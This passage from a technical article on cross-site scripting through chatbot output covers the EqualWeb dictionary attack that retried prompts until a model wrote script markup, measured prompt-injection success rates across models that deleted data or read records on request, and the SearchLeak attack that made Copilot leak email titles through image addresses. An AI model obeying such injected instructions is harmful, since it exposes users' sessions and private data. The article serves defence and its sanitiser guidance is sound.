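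But each conversation had a predictable address, and the server never checked whether the person requesting a conversation owned it. Testers usually report such a gap because it lets an attacker read other people's data, but Quarkslab's team used it to make other people load the attacker's data. They could send the address to a doctor or an administrator, whose browser would display the reply, run the code and send out the session token, and a single click by an administrator would let them take over the whole platform.

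An ownership check would have stopped a doctor from opening a patient's private conversation this way, but not necessarily an administrator authorized to review flagged conversations. Quarkslab therefore listed the handling of the model's output first among its recommendations and put the ownership check among the remaining fixes.

### Making saved output safe at each display

Besides chat history, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian name reports, tickets, comments and generated documents as places where a dangerous reply can be stored. Different teams may have built the pages that show these, often long before the company had a chatbot, and an internal tool may have had less security testing than the public site.

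Cybernews recommends cleaning the reply both before saving it and when displaying it. Cleaning it only before saving has several weaknesses. Replies saved before the filter existed stay dangerous, as do those that an older version of the filter missed. Escaping for HTML before saving would also fill a plain-text export with codes such as `&lt;`, and it would leave an equals sign at the start of a spreadsheet cell, where the program may read the text as a formula. Engineers investigating an attack also need the original reply, which they can keep safely if every page that shows it treats it as text.

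Both sides of a logged conversation need this treatment. In Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, a user's message could run as a script when an administrator clicked "View Messages", according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-50538* (2025). The script could then read the administrator's credentials from local storage. GitLab's *CVE-2025-29192* (2025) describes a related flaw in a chat log that let form and input tags through. An attacker could plant these tags with a prompt and steal what an administrator entered, presumably by imitating a sign-in form.

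A team can easily miss one place where output needs sanitising, as happened in AnythingLLM, an application for chatting about one's own documents. Its Markdown renderer put the description of an image into the HTML without escaping it. This did no harm in most of the application, because the code sanitised the renderer's output before displaying it. The one exception was the caption that the model writes for a chart, according to OSV's *AnythingLLM vulnerable to stored DOM XSS in chart caption renderer* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. An attacker could hide instructions in a document in a shared workspace, and the resulting caption would run a script for every other user who opened the conversation. In Open WebUI, another chat application, the error handling inserted a formula as raw HTML if the maths renderer crashed on it, according to OSV's *Open WebUI*.

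Developers can make such gaps less likely by putting the sanitiser inside the function that renders replies, so nobody has to remember to add it to each new page. To look for remaining gaps, they can save a reply containing the harmless alert image in a test conversation and open it in every console, log and export that can show it, including the pages for failed or flagged messages.

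## EqualWeb's AI dictionary: why variable output cannot be assumed safe

Models often refuse to write dangerous markup, but a site's developers can't rely on those refusals, because the same request may succeed on a later attempt. In February 2025, a researcher with the handle ndevtk published an attack that sent a model the same request ten times a second until a reply contained markup that ran.

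The target was EqualWeb's accessibility widget, a menu of aids for visitors with disabilities. According to EqualWeb's *Accessibility Widget*, a customer can install the widget with one line of code. That line loads EqualWeb's script into the customer's page, where it runs in the customer's origin, so an XSS flaw in the widget affects every site that uses the faulty version. Imperva's *New Vulnerability in Popular Widget Shows Risks of Third-Party Code* reports that EqualWeb's website listed Fiverr, Zara and Avis among its users.

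### A dictionary open to other websites

One of the widget's aids was a dictionary that got its definitions from a language model. The widget accepted text for the dictionary from any website through `postMessage`, the browser function for sending messages between pages. It then inserted the model's definition into the page as HTML. An attacker's website could therefore send text to the dictionary, and the resulting definition could run as code in the page containing the widget.

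In ndevtk's demonstration, the victim visits the attacker's page and clicks on it. The click lets the attacker's page open a tiny pop-up window, which browsers would usually block otherwise. The window loads a page that contains the widget, in this case one on EqualWeb's own site. Every tenth of a second, the attacker's page sends the dictionary a plain-English request to include XSS markup in the definition. About every ten seconds, it toggles the dictionary and reloads the page, presumably so that one failed attempt doesn't block the next. Once a definition contains working markup, the browser runs its script, which sends the page's cookies to the attacker's page.

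ndevtk put the code that sends the cookies in the name of the pop-up window, a label that the opening page sets and scripts inside the window can read. The code therefore never passes through the model, which only had to write a short piece of markup that ran whatever the name contained. This probably made a usable reply more likely.

ndevtk included the theft of cookies, according to a comment in the code, because "company thinks AI is hard to exfiltrate data from". Several companies with reward programmes for security reports used the widget. The one that ndevtk chose rated the flaw as medium and paid $200. ndevtk complained that it had judged the flaw by an alert box and ignored the explanation of how to take over accounts.

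Imperva, a security company, had found an older XSS flaw in the same widget. None of the widget's functions for receiving messages checked the sender, and one of them passed text from the message to jQuery, a JavaScript library that turns a string containing tags into page elements. Debian's *CVE-2022-42960* lists eleven affected versions, the last of them 4.0.1. The message in that attack had to contain the markup, whereas the message in the dictionary attack contained an English sentence and the model supplied the markup.

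EqualWeb fixed the dictionary, but not on its server, so ndevtk warned that some companies might still be using an insecure copy of the library. Other websites could also still send messages to the widget, which might let them change the page's styling or enter keystrokes through its virtual keyboard. Checking the sender's origin would block these messages. Imperva also recommends loading such widgets only when a visitor asks for them, since a script that hasn't loaded can't receive messages.

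### The arithmetic of retrying

A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, so an attack string that fails once will usually fail again. A language model typically builds its reply by choosing each piece of text at random from a list of candidates, some much more likely than others. The same request can therefore produce a refusal one time and the requested markup another time.

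Let p be the chance that one response is unsafe. The chance that it is safe is 1 − p, and if the responses are independent, the chance that n of them are all safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one unsafe response is what remains:

```text
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 63%. With p = 0.5% and n = 1,000, it gives 99.3%. So a model that refuses 199 times out of 200 will almost certainly comply at least once in a thousand attempts.

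At ten requests a second, ndevtk's page could send 1,000 requests in under two minutes, although the server may not have answered every one. Failed attempts do little to hinder the attacker, because the victim is unlikely to read definitions in a window ten pixels wide and EqualWeb's server does the work. A limit on requests per visitor would slow the attack, but the attacker could spread the attempts over many visitors, any one of whom might get the unsafe reply.

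Measurements of prompt injection show how much retrying helps an attacker in practice, although they count harmful actions by AI agents rather than XSS. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in which the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The figures are the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

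| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Formula for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The measured rates are a little lower than the formula predicts, and rounding could explain the difference for Fable 5.1. Among models from other companies, the most robust reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

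With more attempts, the formula can be badly wrong. The news site VentureBeat reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate for 200 attempts was 78.6%.

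Differences in task difficulty could explain the gap. Suppose an attack always works in a fifth of the tasks and never works in the others. The success rate is 20% after one attempt or 200, because retrying only helps where the outcome can change. Attempts are also not independent if a server saves the first reply and returns it to everyone who sends the same request, or if earlier refusals stay in the conversation and the model repeats them.

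An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This objection is reasonable for a company's private agent but weaker for a public widget, because an attacker can open the widget in their own browser and test different wordings before involving a victim.

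### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a team sends its chatbot 300 prompts and no reply contains active markup. The probability p that a reply contains such markup could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 safe replies in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. For any test with no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

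The true rate may be far lower than this bound, or even zero. But the test can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day if the service sends a million responses daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need about three million clean trials. At that rate, the service would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure each day.

Good results for AI agents have the same limit. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, every attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed across 129 test scenarios. That improves on earlier models, but if each scenario counts as one trial, the attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence.

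These bounds also assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the system will receive, but an attacker chooses prompts deliberately. If a team tests the dictionary with a million ordinary words and one definition contains active markup, the estimated rate is one in a million. But if a request worded like ndevtk's gets such markup half the time, an attacker who sends only that request needs two attempts on average. Adding the request to the test set once would barely change the estimated rate.

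The team can thus have an accurate average over everyday use and still know almost nothing about the risk from an attacker. That risk depends on p for the worst wording someone can find, and nobody can list all the wordings. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security for this reason. It also runs tests in which the attacker refines each attempt based on the model's earlier responses. These tests estimate the risk better, but only for the methods the simulated attacker tries.

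### Seven models in the same application

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's experiment with their concert-ticket site, TicketOracle, shows most clearly how much the result depends on the model and the request. **The experiment tested server-side requests, not XSS.** They leave XSS to future work, so their numbers do not estimate how often a model would write a working script.

They ran the tests in April 2026 with seven models and five scenarios. In four scenarios the attacker typed a request into the chat, asking the assistant to check whether a port on the server was open, read private user records, delete data, or make a "blind" request that changed data but returned nothing to the chat. The fifth used the planted concert review and was tested with both the loose prompt and the strict one, which listed the permitted addresses. The table shows successes out of ten trials.

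| Model | Check a port | Read records | Delete data | Blind request | Review, loose prompt | Review, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
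| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four direct attacks used the loose prompt and succeeded in 143 of 280 trials (51%), but that average doesn't represent any of the models well. Gemini never checked a port for the attacker but deleted data every time. DeepSeek R1 complied with almost every direct request but ignored the planted review. GPT-oss refused to read the records when asked directly, but followed the planted review in half the trials.

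GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack, which is a good reason to prefer such models. But even if the trials were independent, ten without a failure in a scenario would leave an upper bound of 26% on the attack success rate. These trials shared one conversation, and Claude's later answers evidently depended on its earlier ones, since its refusals to check a port shrank from long explanations to almost single words. The trials therefore didn't test what happens when an attacker starts a new conversation for each attempt.

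### Temperature, prompt rules and filter models

Developers sometimes try to remove the variation by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the likelier candidates. If the model gives a candidate a score s, the candidate's probability at temperature T is proportional to e^(s/T). Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between any two candidates. If the choice between complying and refusing depended on one word, odds of 1 to 99 for complying would become 1 to 9,801.

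At temperature zero, the program always takes the candidate with the highest score. This stops an attacker from benefiting by repeating a prompt that the model usually refuses. But if the attacker finds a wording for which compliance has a probability of 60%, temperature zero raises that to 100%. The attacker can also keep retrying with different wordings, because changing a word in the prompt produces a new set of scores. The same prompt can still produce different replies at temperature zero, because small rounding differences on the provider's computers occasionally change which candidate scores highest. TicketOracle used each model's default temperature, so its results don't show what a setting of zero would have done.

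A rule in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can also lower p. For XSS, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest a rule against producing HTML or JavaScript. In their experiment, the strict prompt stopped GPT-oss from following the planted review, but it did not stop Llama. A team that tested only GPT-oss would have concluded that the rule solved the problem, and could have been left vulnerable after switching to a cheaper model.

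A second model could also read each reply and block unsafe ones. If the first model writes unsafe markup in 1% of replies and the filter misses 5% of those, only 0.05% get through, provided the two errors are independent. That is a twentyfold improvement, but an attacker would still have a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 10,000. The errors may not be independent, since an unusual notation that leads the first model to write unsafe markup could also get past the filter. A stricter filter would miss fewer unsafe replies but block more harmless ones.

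Anthropic uses two filters in some of its agent products. One inspects incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. According to VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a useful reduction that still leaves the rate above half. Ready-made filters may also miss the problem entirely. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed the checks in Guardrails AI, a toolkit for filtering model inputs and outputs, and found that most did not apply to the attacks they were studying. The exception was a check for database queries.

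All of these measures lower p and are worth using where a model can take actions. If the widget had inserted its definitions through `textContent`, p would not have mattered for XSS.

### Unsafe output without an attacker

A model can also produce active markup in response to a legitimate request. A writer at the chatbot company Quickchat AI asked ChatGPT to edit an image in SVG, a format that describes drawings with HTML-like tags. The page should have shown the edited code as text, but it treated the code as part of the page and tried to draw the image. The image was malformed, so a small broken-image icon appeared. The "Copy code" button still returned exactly the text the writer had asked for.

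The incident was harmless, but the page had interpreted model output as markup even though nobody had attacked it. SVG can contain scripts, so the same mistake could have run code if the page had allowed them. The model had responded correctly. For a request like this, a better model is more likely to return complete, working markup, and the probability p of active output may be close to 100%.

Lessons on web programming carry the same risk. If a student asks how a sign-in form works and the page inserts the example without escaping it, a working form appears in the middle of the answer. Even an answer about arithmetic can go wrong, because the parser may read the "<" in "a<b" as the start of a tag and hide the text that follows. Missing text like this suggests that the page is parsing replies as HTML.

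### XSS flaws in code that models write

When a developer asks a model to write part of a website, the code may contain an XSS flaw that someone else can exploit later. Veracode, a security company that sells tools for finding such flaws, has tested the code written by more than 100 models. In the latest round, described in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models wrote code that was secure against XSS in only 15% of the relevant tasks, compared with 83% for SQL injection.

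Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the test's 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw, so 20 of them concern XSS. Each task is a single function with a piece missing and a comment describing what the piece should do. A developer could complete it safely or unsafely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then runs its own scanner on the completed function to look for the flaw being tested.

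Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports an overall pass rate of 56%, against 55% in the first report a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models in the latest round, at 68%, below the previous year's best of 72%. Models that reason before answering scored 56%, against 51% for the others. Almost all the code was free of syntax errors, so a developer who only checks whether it runs will not notice the flaws.

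The difference between XSS and SQL injection probably comes from how much a model must know about the rest of the program. A parameterised query is a standard pattern that is safe for any value. To prevent XSS, a programmer has to recognise that a variable may contain a stranger's text and choose the right escaping for where it appears in the page. Veracode acknowledges that a model may be unable to tell from a single function which variables need escaping.

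For the same reason, the 15% does not measure the share of finished websites that are safe. Many web frameworks escape text automatically, and a developer may review the code or ask for a secure version. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) states that the test used the models on their own, without the tools and human checks that a company might have. The pass rates for the four types of flaw also average 49% if each type counts equally, not the published 56%, so the figures may cover different sets of models or tasks.

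*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a study by other researchers using a different method, examined 81 pieces of code from each of seven tools and found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of them, depending on the tool. The study covered many kinds of flaw besides XSS, and everyday code may have fewer flaws because the study's tasks were related to common vulnerabilities.

A developer who asks a coding model for a function that adds chatbot replies to a page could easily receive one that uses `innerHTML`. Once the developer has saved the function, its code no longer varies, so a reviewer or a scanner can find the unsafe line before the chatbot writes any replies.

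## DOMPurify and the browser's Sanitizer API: cleaning HTML before display

A developer who finds `innerHTML` in a chat window's code can change it to `textContent`, which removes the XSS flaw but also all the formatting. Most companies want their chatbot to write headings, lists and links, so they need a way to let some markup through and stop the rest.

### Three ways to display an answer

The hotel's developer could escape everything, but the guest would then see `**Breakfast**` with its asterisks. Escaping everything is good enough for a chatbot that answers in a sentence or two, and the developer can ask the model not to use formatting.

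The developer could also accept Markdown with raw HTML switched off. The renderer then creates elements only from Markdown's own notation, so an HTML image tag with an event handler appears as text. This suits most chat windows. According to a guide by cloudstreet-dev, most modern renderers don't let raw HTML through by default, but some do.

Finally, the developer could accept HTML and clean it with a sanitiser. An application may need this if its answers contain things that Markdown can't express, such as merged table cells, or if its developers told the model to answer in HTML, as Eurostar's did. This is the riskiest choice, because the reply can contain anything that HTML allows and the application relies on the sanitiser alone to remove what is dangerous. A sanitiser is also useful after a Markdown renderer, in case the renderer has a flaw.

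### One answer, step by step

Suppose the hotel accepts HTML and the model returns this:

```html
<b>Breakfast</b> runs from 7 to 10. See the <a href="https://hotel.example/menu">menu</a>.
<img src='x' onerror='alert(1)'>
```

The developer uses DOMPurify, a popular open-source sanitiser from the security company Cure53. It takes two lines:

```js
const clean = DOMPurify.sanitize(reply);
box.innerHTML = clean;
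```

DOMPurify first has the browser parse the reply into a separate document that is never displayed. The result is a tree with a `b`, an `a` and an `img` element. The browser doesn't fetch the picture in this document, so loading can't fail and the handler can't run.

DOMPurify then goes through the tree and checks every element and attribute against its approved list. If an attribute holds a URL, it also checks how the URL begins.

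| Part of the reply | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `b` | Approved element | Stays |
| `a` | Approved element | Stays |
| `href` | Approved attribute, and the address begins with `https:` | Stays |
| `img` | Approved element | Stays |
| `src` | Approved attribute with an ordinary address | Stays |
| `onerror` | Not on the list | DOMPurify removes it |

DOMPurify turns what remains back into a string:

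```html
<b>Breakfast</b> runs from 7 to 10. See the <a href="https://hotel.example/menu">menu</a>.
<img src="x">
```

The second line of the program assigns this string to `innerHTML`. The browser parses it again, this time as the contents of `box`, and inserts the result into the page. The guest sees a bold word, a working link and a broken-image icon. The image still fails to load, but no handler remains to run. If the link's address had begun with `javascript:`, DOMPurify would have deleted the address and left the word "menu", which would do nothing when clicked.

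DOMPurify's default list of allowed elements suits general web content and includes images and forms. A chat window can usually manage with paragraphs, lists, tables, code, bold, italics and links. The developer should write a list of these elements to keep. OpenReplay, a company that makes tools for web developers, also considers this safer than listing what to remove. A list of forbidden elements goes out of date as HTML grows. According to Igalia's *BCD Changes Report* (2026), the compatibility data for Chrome gained elements called `camera`, `microphone` and `install` in September 2026, and a list of forbidden elements from 2025 would have let all three through.

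### Mutation XSS

The browser parses the reply twice, once for DOMPurify and once for `innerHTML`, and the second parse can produce a different tree from the first. In a mutation XSS (mXSS) attack, an attacker can exploit this with markup that is harmless when DOMPurify inspects it but turns into code when the browser parses it again.

It is possible because the parser's rules depend on where the text is. In a paragraph, anything between an attribute's quotation marks is part of that attribute. But a few elements, such as `xmp`, an obsolete element for showing example code, contain only raw text. Inside them, the parser ignores quotation marks and every tag except the element's closing tag.

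Suppose a reply contains an image whose quoted alt text is a closing `xmp` tag followed by a second image with an event handler. DOMPurify parses this as one image with odd alt text and keeps it. If the application then places the cleaned string inside an `xmp` element and parses it again, the parser ends that element at the closing tag in the alt text. It then parses the second image as markup, and the image's handler runs.

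Camilo Vera of Fluid Attacks and Cristian Vargas of VulnCheck found that HTML cleaned by DOMPurify could turn back into code when placed inside certain elements. DOMPurify's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-H8R8-WCCR-V5F2* (2026), lists six: `script`, `xmp`, `iframe`, `noembed`, `noframes` and `noscript`. According to Fluid Attacks' *DOMPurify mXSS via Re-Contextualization*, the flaw affects versions 3.1.3 to 3.3.1 and is fixed in 3.3.2. Fluid Attacks rates its severity 5.3 out of 10, while OSV's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026) gives 6.9. The only difference between the two ratings is whether the victim has to do anything for the attack to work.

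The same flaw received a second number in July, as OSV's *CVE-2026-65914* shows by linking to the March advisory, so a team that counts entries may count it twice. DOMPurify had several other flaws in 2026:

- On March 3, two database entries appeared. OSV's *GHSA-v8jm-5vwx-cfxm* (2026) describes a way past the sanitiser in versions 3.1.3 to 3.2.6 and 2.5.3 to 2.5.8. NVD's *CVE-2026-0540* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, links to an advisory that blames raw-text elements missing from one of DOMPurify's checks.
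- In April, Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41239* described a failure in an option that strips template expressions. Frameworks such as Vue 2 run text between double curly braces as code, so DOMPurify can delete such text. This worked when DOMPurify returned a string but not when it returned finished DOM elements.
- In June, Renovate's *chore(deps): update dependency dompurify to v3.4.9* (2026), an automatic update notice, reported a flaw in the mode that cleans an existing element in place. An attacker who controlled the outermost element could make DOMPurify leave its attributes alone.

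Most of these flaws need an unusual setting or an unsafe step after cleaning. A chat window that gives DOMPurify a string and puts the result straight into an ordinary `div` would not have met the conditions for the `xmp`, template or in-place flaws. The developer should avoid changing the string after cleaning it, even by wrapping it in another tag.

### setHTML: a sanitiser inside the browser

Browser makers have been trying to remove the second parse. Frederik Braun, who works on security at Mozilla and helps write the specification for the browser's Sanitizer API, first wanted a function that takes a string and returns a clean one, like DOMPurify's. But a developer could still put that string in the wrong place. As Braun explained in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (2025), the group therefore chose a method that returns nothing:

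```js
box.setHTML(reply);
```

The browser parses the reply once, as the contents of `box`, removes whatever its rules forbid and inserts the remaining elements. It doesn't return a cleaned string that a developer could wrap or parse again. A developer can still get one by reading `box.innerHTML`, but MDN warns that assigning that string to another element is unsafe.

`setHTML` handles the hotel's reply slightly differently than DOMPurify does. It keeps the bold word and the link but removes the whole picture by default, as an example in Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* shows. A developer can configure it to allow pictures, but no configuration can make it allow scripts, frames, embedded objects or event handlers. Developers who need those can use another method, `setHTMLUnsafe`, which is unsuitable for displaying chat replies.

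Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the new API, in February 2026, and Chrome 146 followed on March 10, according to Chrome for Developers (2026). Chrome had released an earlier version and withdrawn it, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship*. Safari is the main browser that lacks the API. The table combines support data from web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* with Trusted Types dates from Wang (2025), *Intent to ship*.

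| Feature | Chrome and Edge | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| `setHTML` | 146 | 148 | No support |
| Trusted Types | 83 | 148 | 26 |

The makers of WebKit, Safari's engine, support the idea, and Lee (2025), in *Implement Sanitizer API*, opened a task for it in December 2025. In September 2026 Igalia's data still listed a closely related sanitiser option in only two of the three main browser engines. Developers therefore still need DOMPurify for visitors who use Safari:

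```js
if (box.setHTML) {
  box.setHTML(reply);
} else {
  box.innerHTML = DOMPurify.sanitize(reply);
}
```

With the default settings, a guest using Safari would see a broken picture that a guest using Firefox would not. Giving both sanitisers the same short list avoids this and leaves the team with only one set of rules to test.

The developer Hong Minhee criticised the API because it doesn't help servers, where applications often clean HTML before storing it. Server programs must still use DOMPurify with a simulated browser, or another library that may parse HTML differently from real browsers. The criticism is fair for emails and exported transcripts, but a function that returned a string would have brought back mutation XSS. A chat window avoids the problem because it has a real browser available when it displays the HTML.

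### Trusted Types: making sure nobody skips the cleaning

A team can choose a good sanitiser and still forget to call it in one place, as AnythingLLM's developers did with a chart caption. Trusted Types help catch such omissions. Once a site's Content Security Policy requires them, assigning an ordinary string to `innerHTML` or a similar sink causes an error. The sink accepts only a special object, which the site's code can create by passing the string through a function called a policy. With enforcement on, AnythingLLM's unsanitised caption would have caused an error the first time a developer opened a chart.

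The browser checks that the string has passed through a policy, but it doesn't check what the policy did. MDN's *Trusted Types API* points out that developers must write the cleaning themselves. The following policy satisfies the browser completely:

```js
trustedTypes.createPolicy("chat", {
  createHTML: (reply) => reply
});
```

This policy returns the reply unchanged, so the image's handler would still run. A developer might well write one to silence errors from an old library, intending to replace it later. Naming it "default" is even worse, because the browser then applies it automatically to every ordinary string that reaches a sink. This removes both the errors and the protection, although the site's headers still show that Trusted Types are on. Anyone reviewing such a site should therefore read the code of the policies.

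Braun, in *Perfect types with `setHTML()`*, argued that policies need constant attention from people who know security, which is too much to ask of every web developer. Braun's alternative is to require Trusted Types and forbid all policies:

```text
require-trusted-types-for 'script'; trusted-types 'none';
```

No code can then create the special object, so `innerHTML` stops accepting HTML. `setHTML` still works, because it always cleans its input and the browser exempts it from the check.

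This rule is attractive but causes a problem in Safari, which enforces Trusted Types and lacks `setHTML`. Falling back on DOMPurify would probably fail there too, because it relies on the browser's parsing functions, which are themselves restricted sinks. Jun Kokatsu, whose idea Braun was extending, had relied on React, a framework that creates page elements one by one without parsing HTML. A chat window that turns Markdown into elements this way could use the strict rule in all the main browsers today.

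### Where Markdown lets code back in

Switching off raw HTML in a Markdown renderer removes only the tags the model writes. The renderer still creates elements, and some can carry code. The simplest case is a link whose URL begins with `javascript:`, as in N45HT's report on DeepSeek. A filter that searches for that word is easy to bypass, because browsers ignore tabs and line breaks inside a URL. It is safer to parse the link with the browser's URL parser and then accept only `https:`, `http:` and perhaps `mailto:`.

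Plug-ins are harder to keep track of. Many chat windows use them to colour program code, typeset formulas or draw diagrams, and the security company Escape describes each one as a second generator of HTML after the first. OneUptime, a program for monitoring websites, used the plug-in Mermaid to draw diagrams from short text descriptions. It ran Mermaid with a permissive setting and inserted the finished drawing through `innerHTML`. A Mermaid instruction that makes part of a diagram clickable could then run code wherever OneUptime displayed Markdown, including on public status pages.

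Escape argues that Markdown renderers could once trust their input because it came from a signed-in person whom the company could identify, whereas a model's text has no such author. That may be true of notes inside a company, but forums and comment sections could never trust their input, and the Samy worm came from an identifiable, signed-in user. The main change is that teams now use renderers meant for their own notes to display text from anywhere.

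Some developers also invent their own notation so that a model can place a button or a chart in its answer. In 2026 the security researcher ferreiraklet described such a system, used in a dashboard for managing property businesses, in *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*. The assistant's answers could contain directives, each made up of a colon, the name of an HTML element, the element's content in square brackets and its attributes in curly braces. The chat window turned each directive into the element it named, with whatever attributes the braces contained. The renderer also created frames, though the developers may have had buttons in mind.

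ferreiraklet first asked the assistant to repeat a directive for a frame with a script inside, and an alert box opened. This was only self-XSS. But the server that stored the property records numbered them in sequence and never checked who owned them. By changing the number in a request, ferreiraklet could rename another customer's property, and the new name was a directive.

The victim then didn't have to do anything unusual. When the customer asked the assistant to show the calendar for the business, the model looked up the name and included it in the answer, and the chat window created the frame. The frame's content was in its `srcdoc` attribute, and the browser gives such a frame the origin of the surrounding page unless the site sandboxes it. The script inside could therefore read the customer's access token, which was valid for 30 days, from local storage and send it elsewhere. A web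 application firewall stood in front of both servers, but it apparently inspected only the first part of a long request, so padding got past it.

The company clearly had to fix the missing ownership check, but an instruction could also have reached the model through an uploaded document or any record that several people are allowed to edit.

As with DeepSeek's Markdown links, a sanitiser has to run after the conversion, because the frame doesn't exist until then. DOMPurify, with its default list, and `setHTML` both remove frames. It would be even better if the renderer supported only a few directives, such as one for a button, and ignored any attribute the developer hadn't planned for.

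PortSwigger's *Lab*, a training exercise from a company that makes security-testing tools, shows the same problem in an online shop. The shop escapes customers' reviews on its product pages, so markup in a review appears as text. The chat assistant repeats the same review in a window that doesn't escape it, and the code runs. The model's reply includes a warning that one of the reviews contains potentially harmful code, but the code still opens an alert box.

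### Why a sanitiser should not be the only defence

A sanitiser always treats a given string the same way, unlike the prompt rules and filter models described in EqualWeb's case. Leaving it out of an application that displays formatted answers is hard to justify.

But when a sanitiser misses something, it misses it every time, even if it is built into the browser. Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome’s Sanitizer API* (2026) appeared on May 22, just over ten weeks after Chrome shipped the feature. The built-in version is easier to repair because Chrome's developers can fix it for most users with one browser update, whereas a DOMPurify fix protects a site only after the site's developers install it. A strict Content Security Policy provides a second barrier in both cases.

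The other weakness of sanitisers is that the markup they allow can still do harm. In May 2026 the security company Permiso showed that hidden instructions in a web page could make ChatGPT add a false security notice to its summary of the page. The notice included an image of a QR code. Users who scanned it with a phone went to the attacker's address, which never appeared on the screen as text. The attack needed no script, and a sanitiser that allows images would have removed nothing.

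Loading a picture can also send data to another server. If the chat window displays the answer as the model writes it, but the sanitiser waits for the finished text, the data can be sent before the sanitiser starts. A hotel chatbot that only needs to describe breakfast can leave pictures off the approved list.

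## SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: data theft by image before cleaning

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for companies. Copilot's page displayed a picture for a moment before turning its HTML into harmless text. By then the browser had sent the title of one of the victim's emails to another server, without running any script.

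A browser loads images without waiting for a click, and an image's address can include private data. The server that receives the request can record the address even if it has no such image. In a post on prompt injection, Microsoft (2025) described how attackers use this. The attacker's text makes the model look up some of the user's data and write it into the address of an image on the attacker's server. If the hotel's chatbot could see bookings, for example, it might write an image address containing a guest's name and room number, and the guest would see at most a broken-image icon. A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it.

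### A search request that contains instructions

Copilot Enterprise Search answers questions about a company's emails, meetings and files. The URL of its search page can include a search request, so people can bookmark or share a search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot gave this request to its model as a prompt, so the model followed any instructions in it.

The attacker writes a link with a search request that instructs Copilot to find an email, take its title, replace the spaces with underscores and put the result into an image's address. The victim receives the link by email or chat. According to The Next Web, phishing filters were unlikely to stop it because it led to a genuine Microsoft domain. When the victim clicks the link, Copilot searches the mailbox with the victim's permissions, without waiting for a key press, and writes an answer that includes the image.

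This closely resembles reflected XSS, in which a search page repeats a malicious search term from a link. Varonis advises companies to look for Copilot links that contain HTML tags or instructions to put data into image addresses. That would catch the published version, which included the image tag openly, but an attacker could instead describe or encode the tag, as Rehberger did with DeepSeek. A more reliable defense would be for Copilot to put the link's text into the search box and wait for the user to press Enter, although some users would probably press it anyway.

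Varonis had already used such a link in Reprompt, an attack on the personal version of Copilot. Dor Yardeni, Varonis's director of cybersecurity research, confirmed in eSecurityPlanet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Reprompt and SearchLeak use the same delivery method.

An email's title can be worth stealing because many services put sign-in codes there. In Varonis's example, the attacker's log shows a request for a picture in a folder called `Your_Security_Code_847291`. An attacker could ask a service to send the victim such a code and then send the victim the link. Varonis also lists the text of emails, meeting notes and salary files among the things at risk. These are at risk because Copilot can read whatever the user can. However, the published prompt takes only a title, and a long document would not fit into one image address.

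### Why the cleaning came too late

Language models produce an answer in small pieces, and most chat windows stream it, displaying each piece as it arrives. To guard against dangerous HTML, Copilot's page put the finished answer into a code block, where markup appears as text. The page presumably escaped the markup too, because browsers still display images inside a `code` element. While the answer was streaming, however, the page inserted the HTML unchanged.

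| Answer so far | State of the page | Has the data left? |
|---|---|---|
| A few ordinary words | The words appear | No |
| The words and half an image tag | No image yet, because the tag is incomplete | No |
| The words and the whole image tag | The browser creates the image and requests its address | Yes |
| More text after the image | The text appears | Yes |
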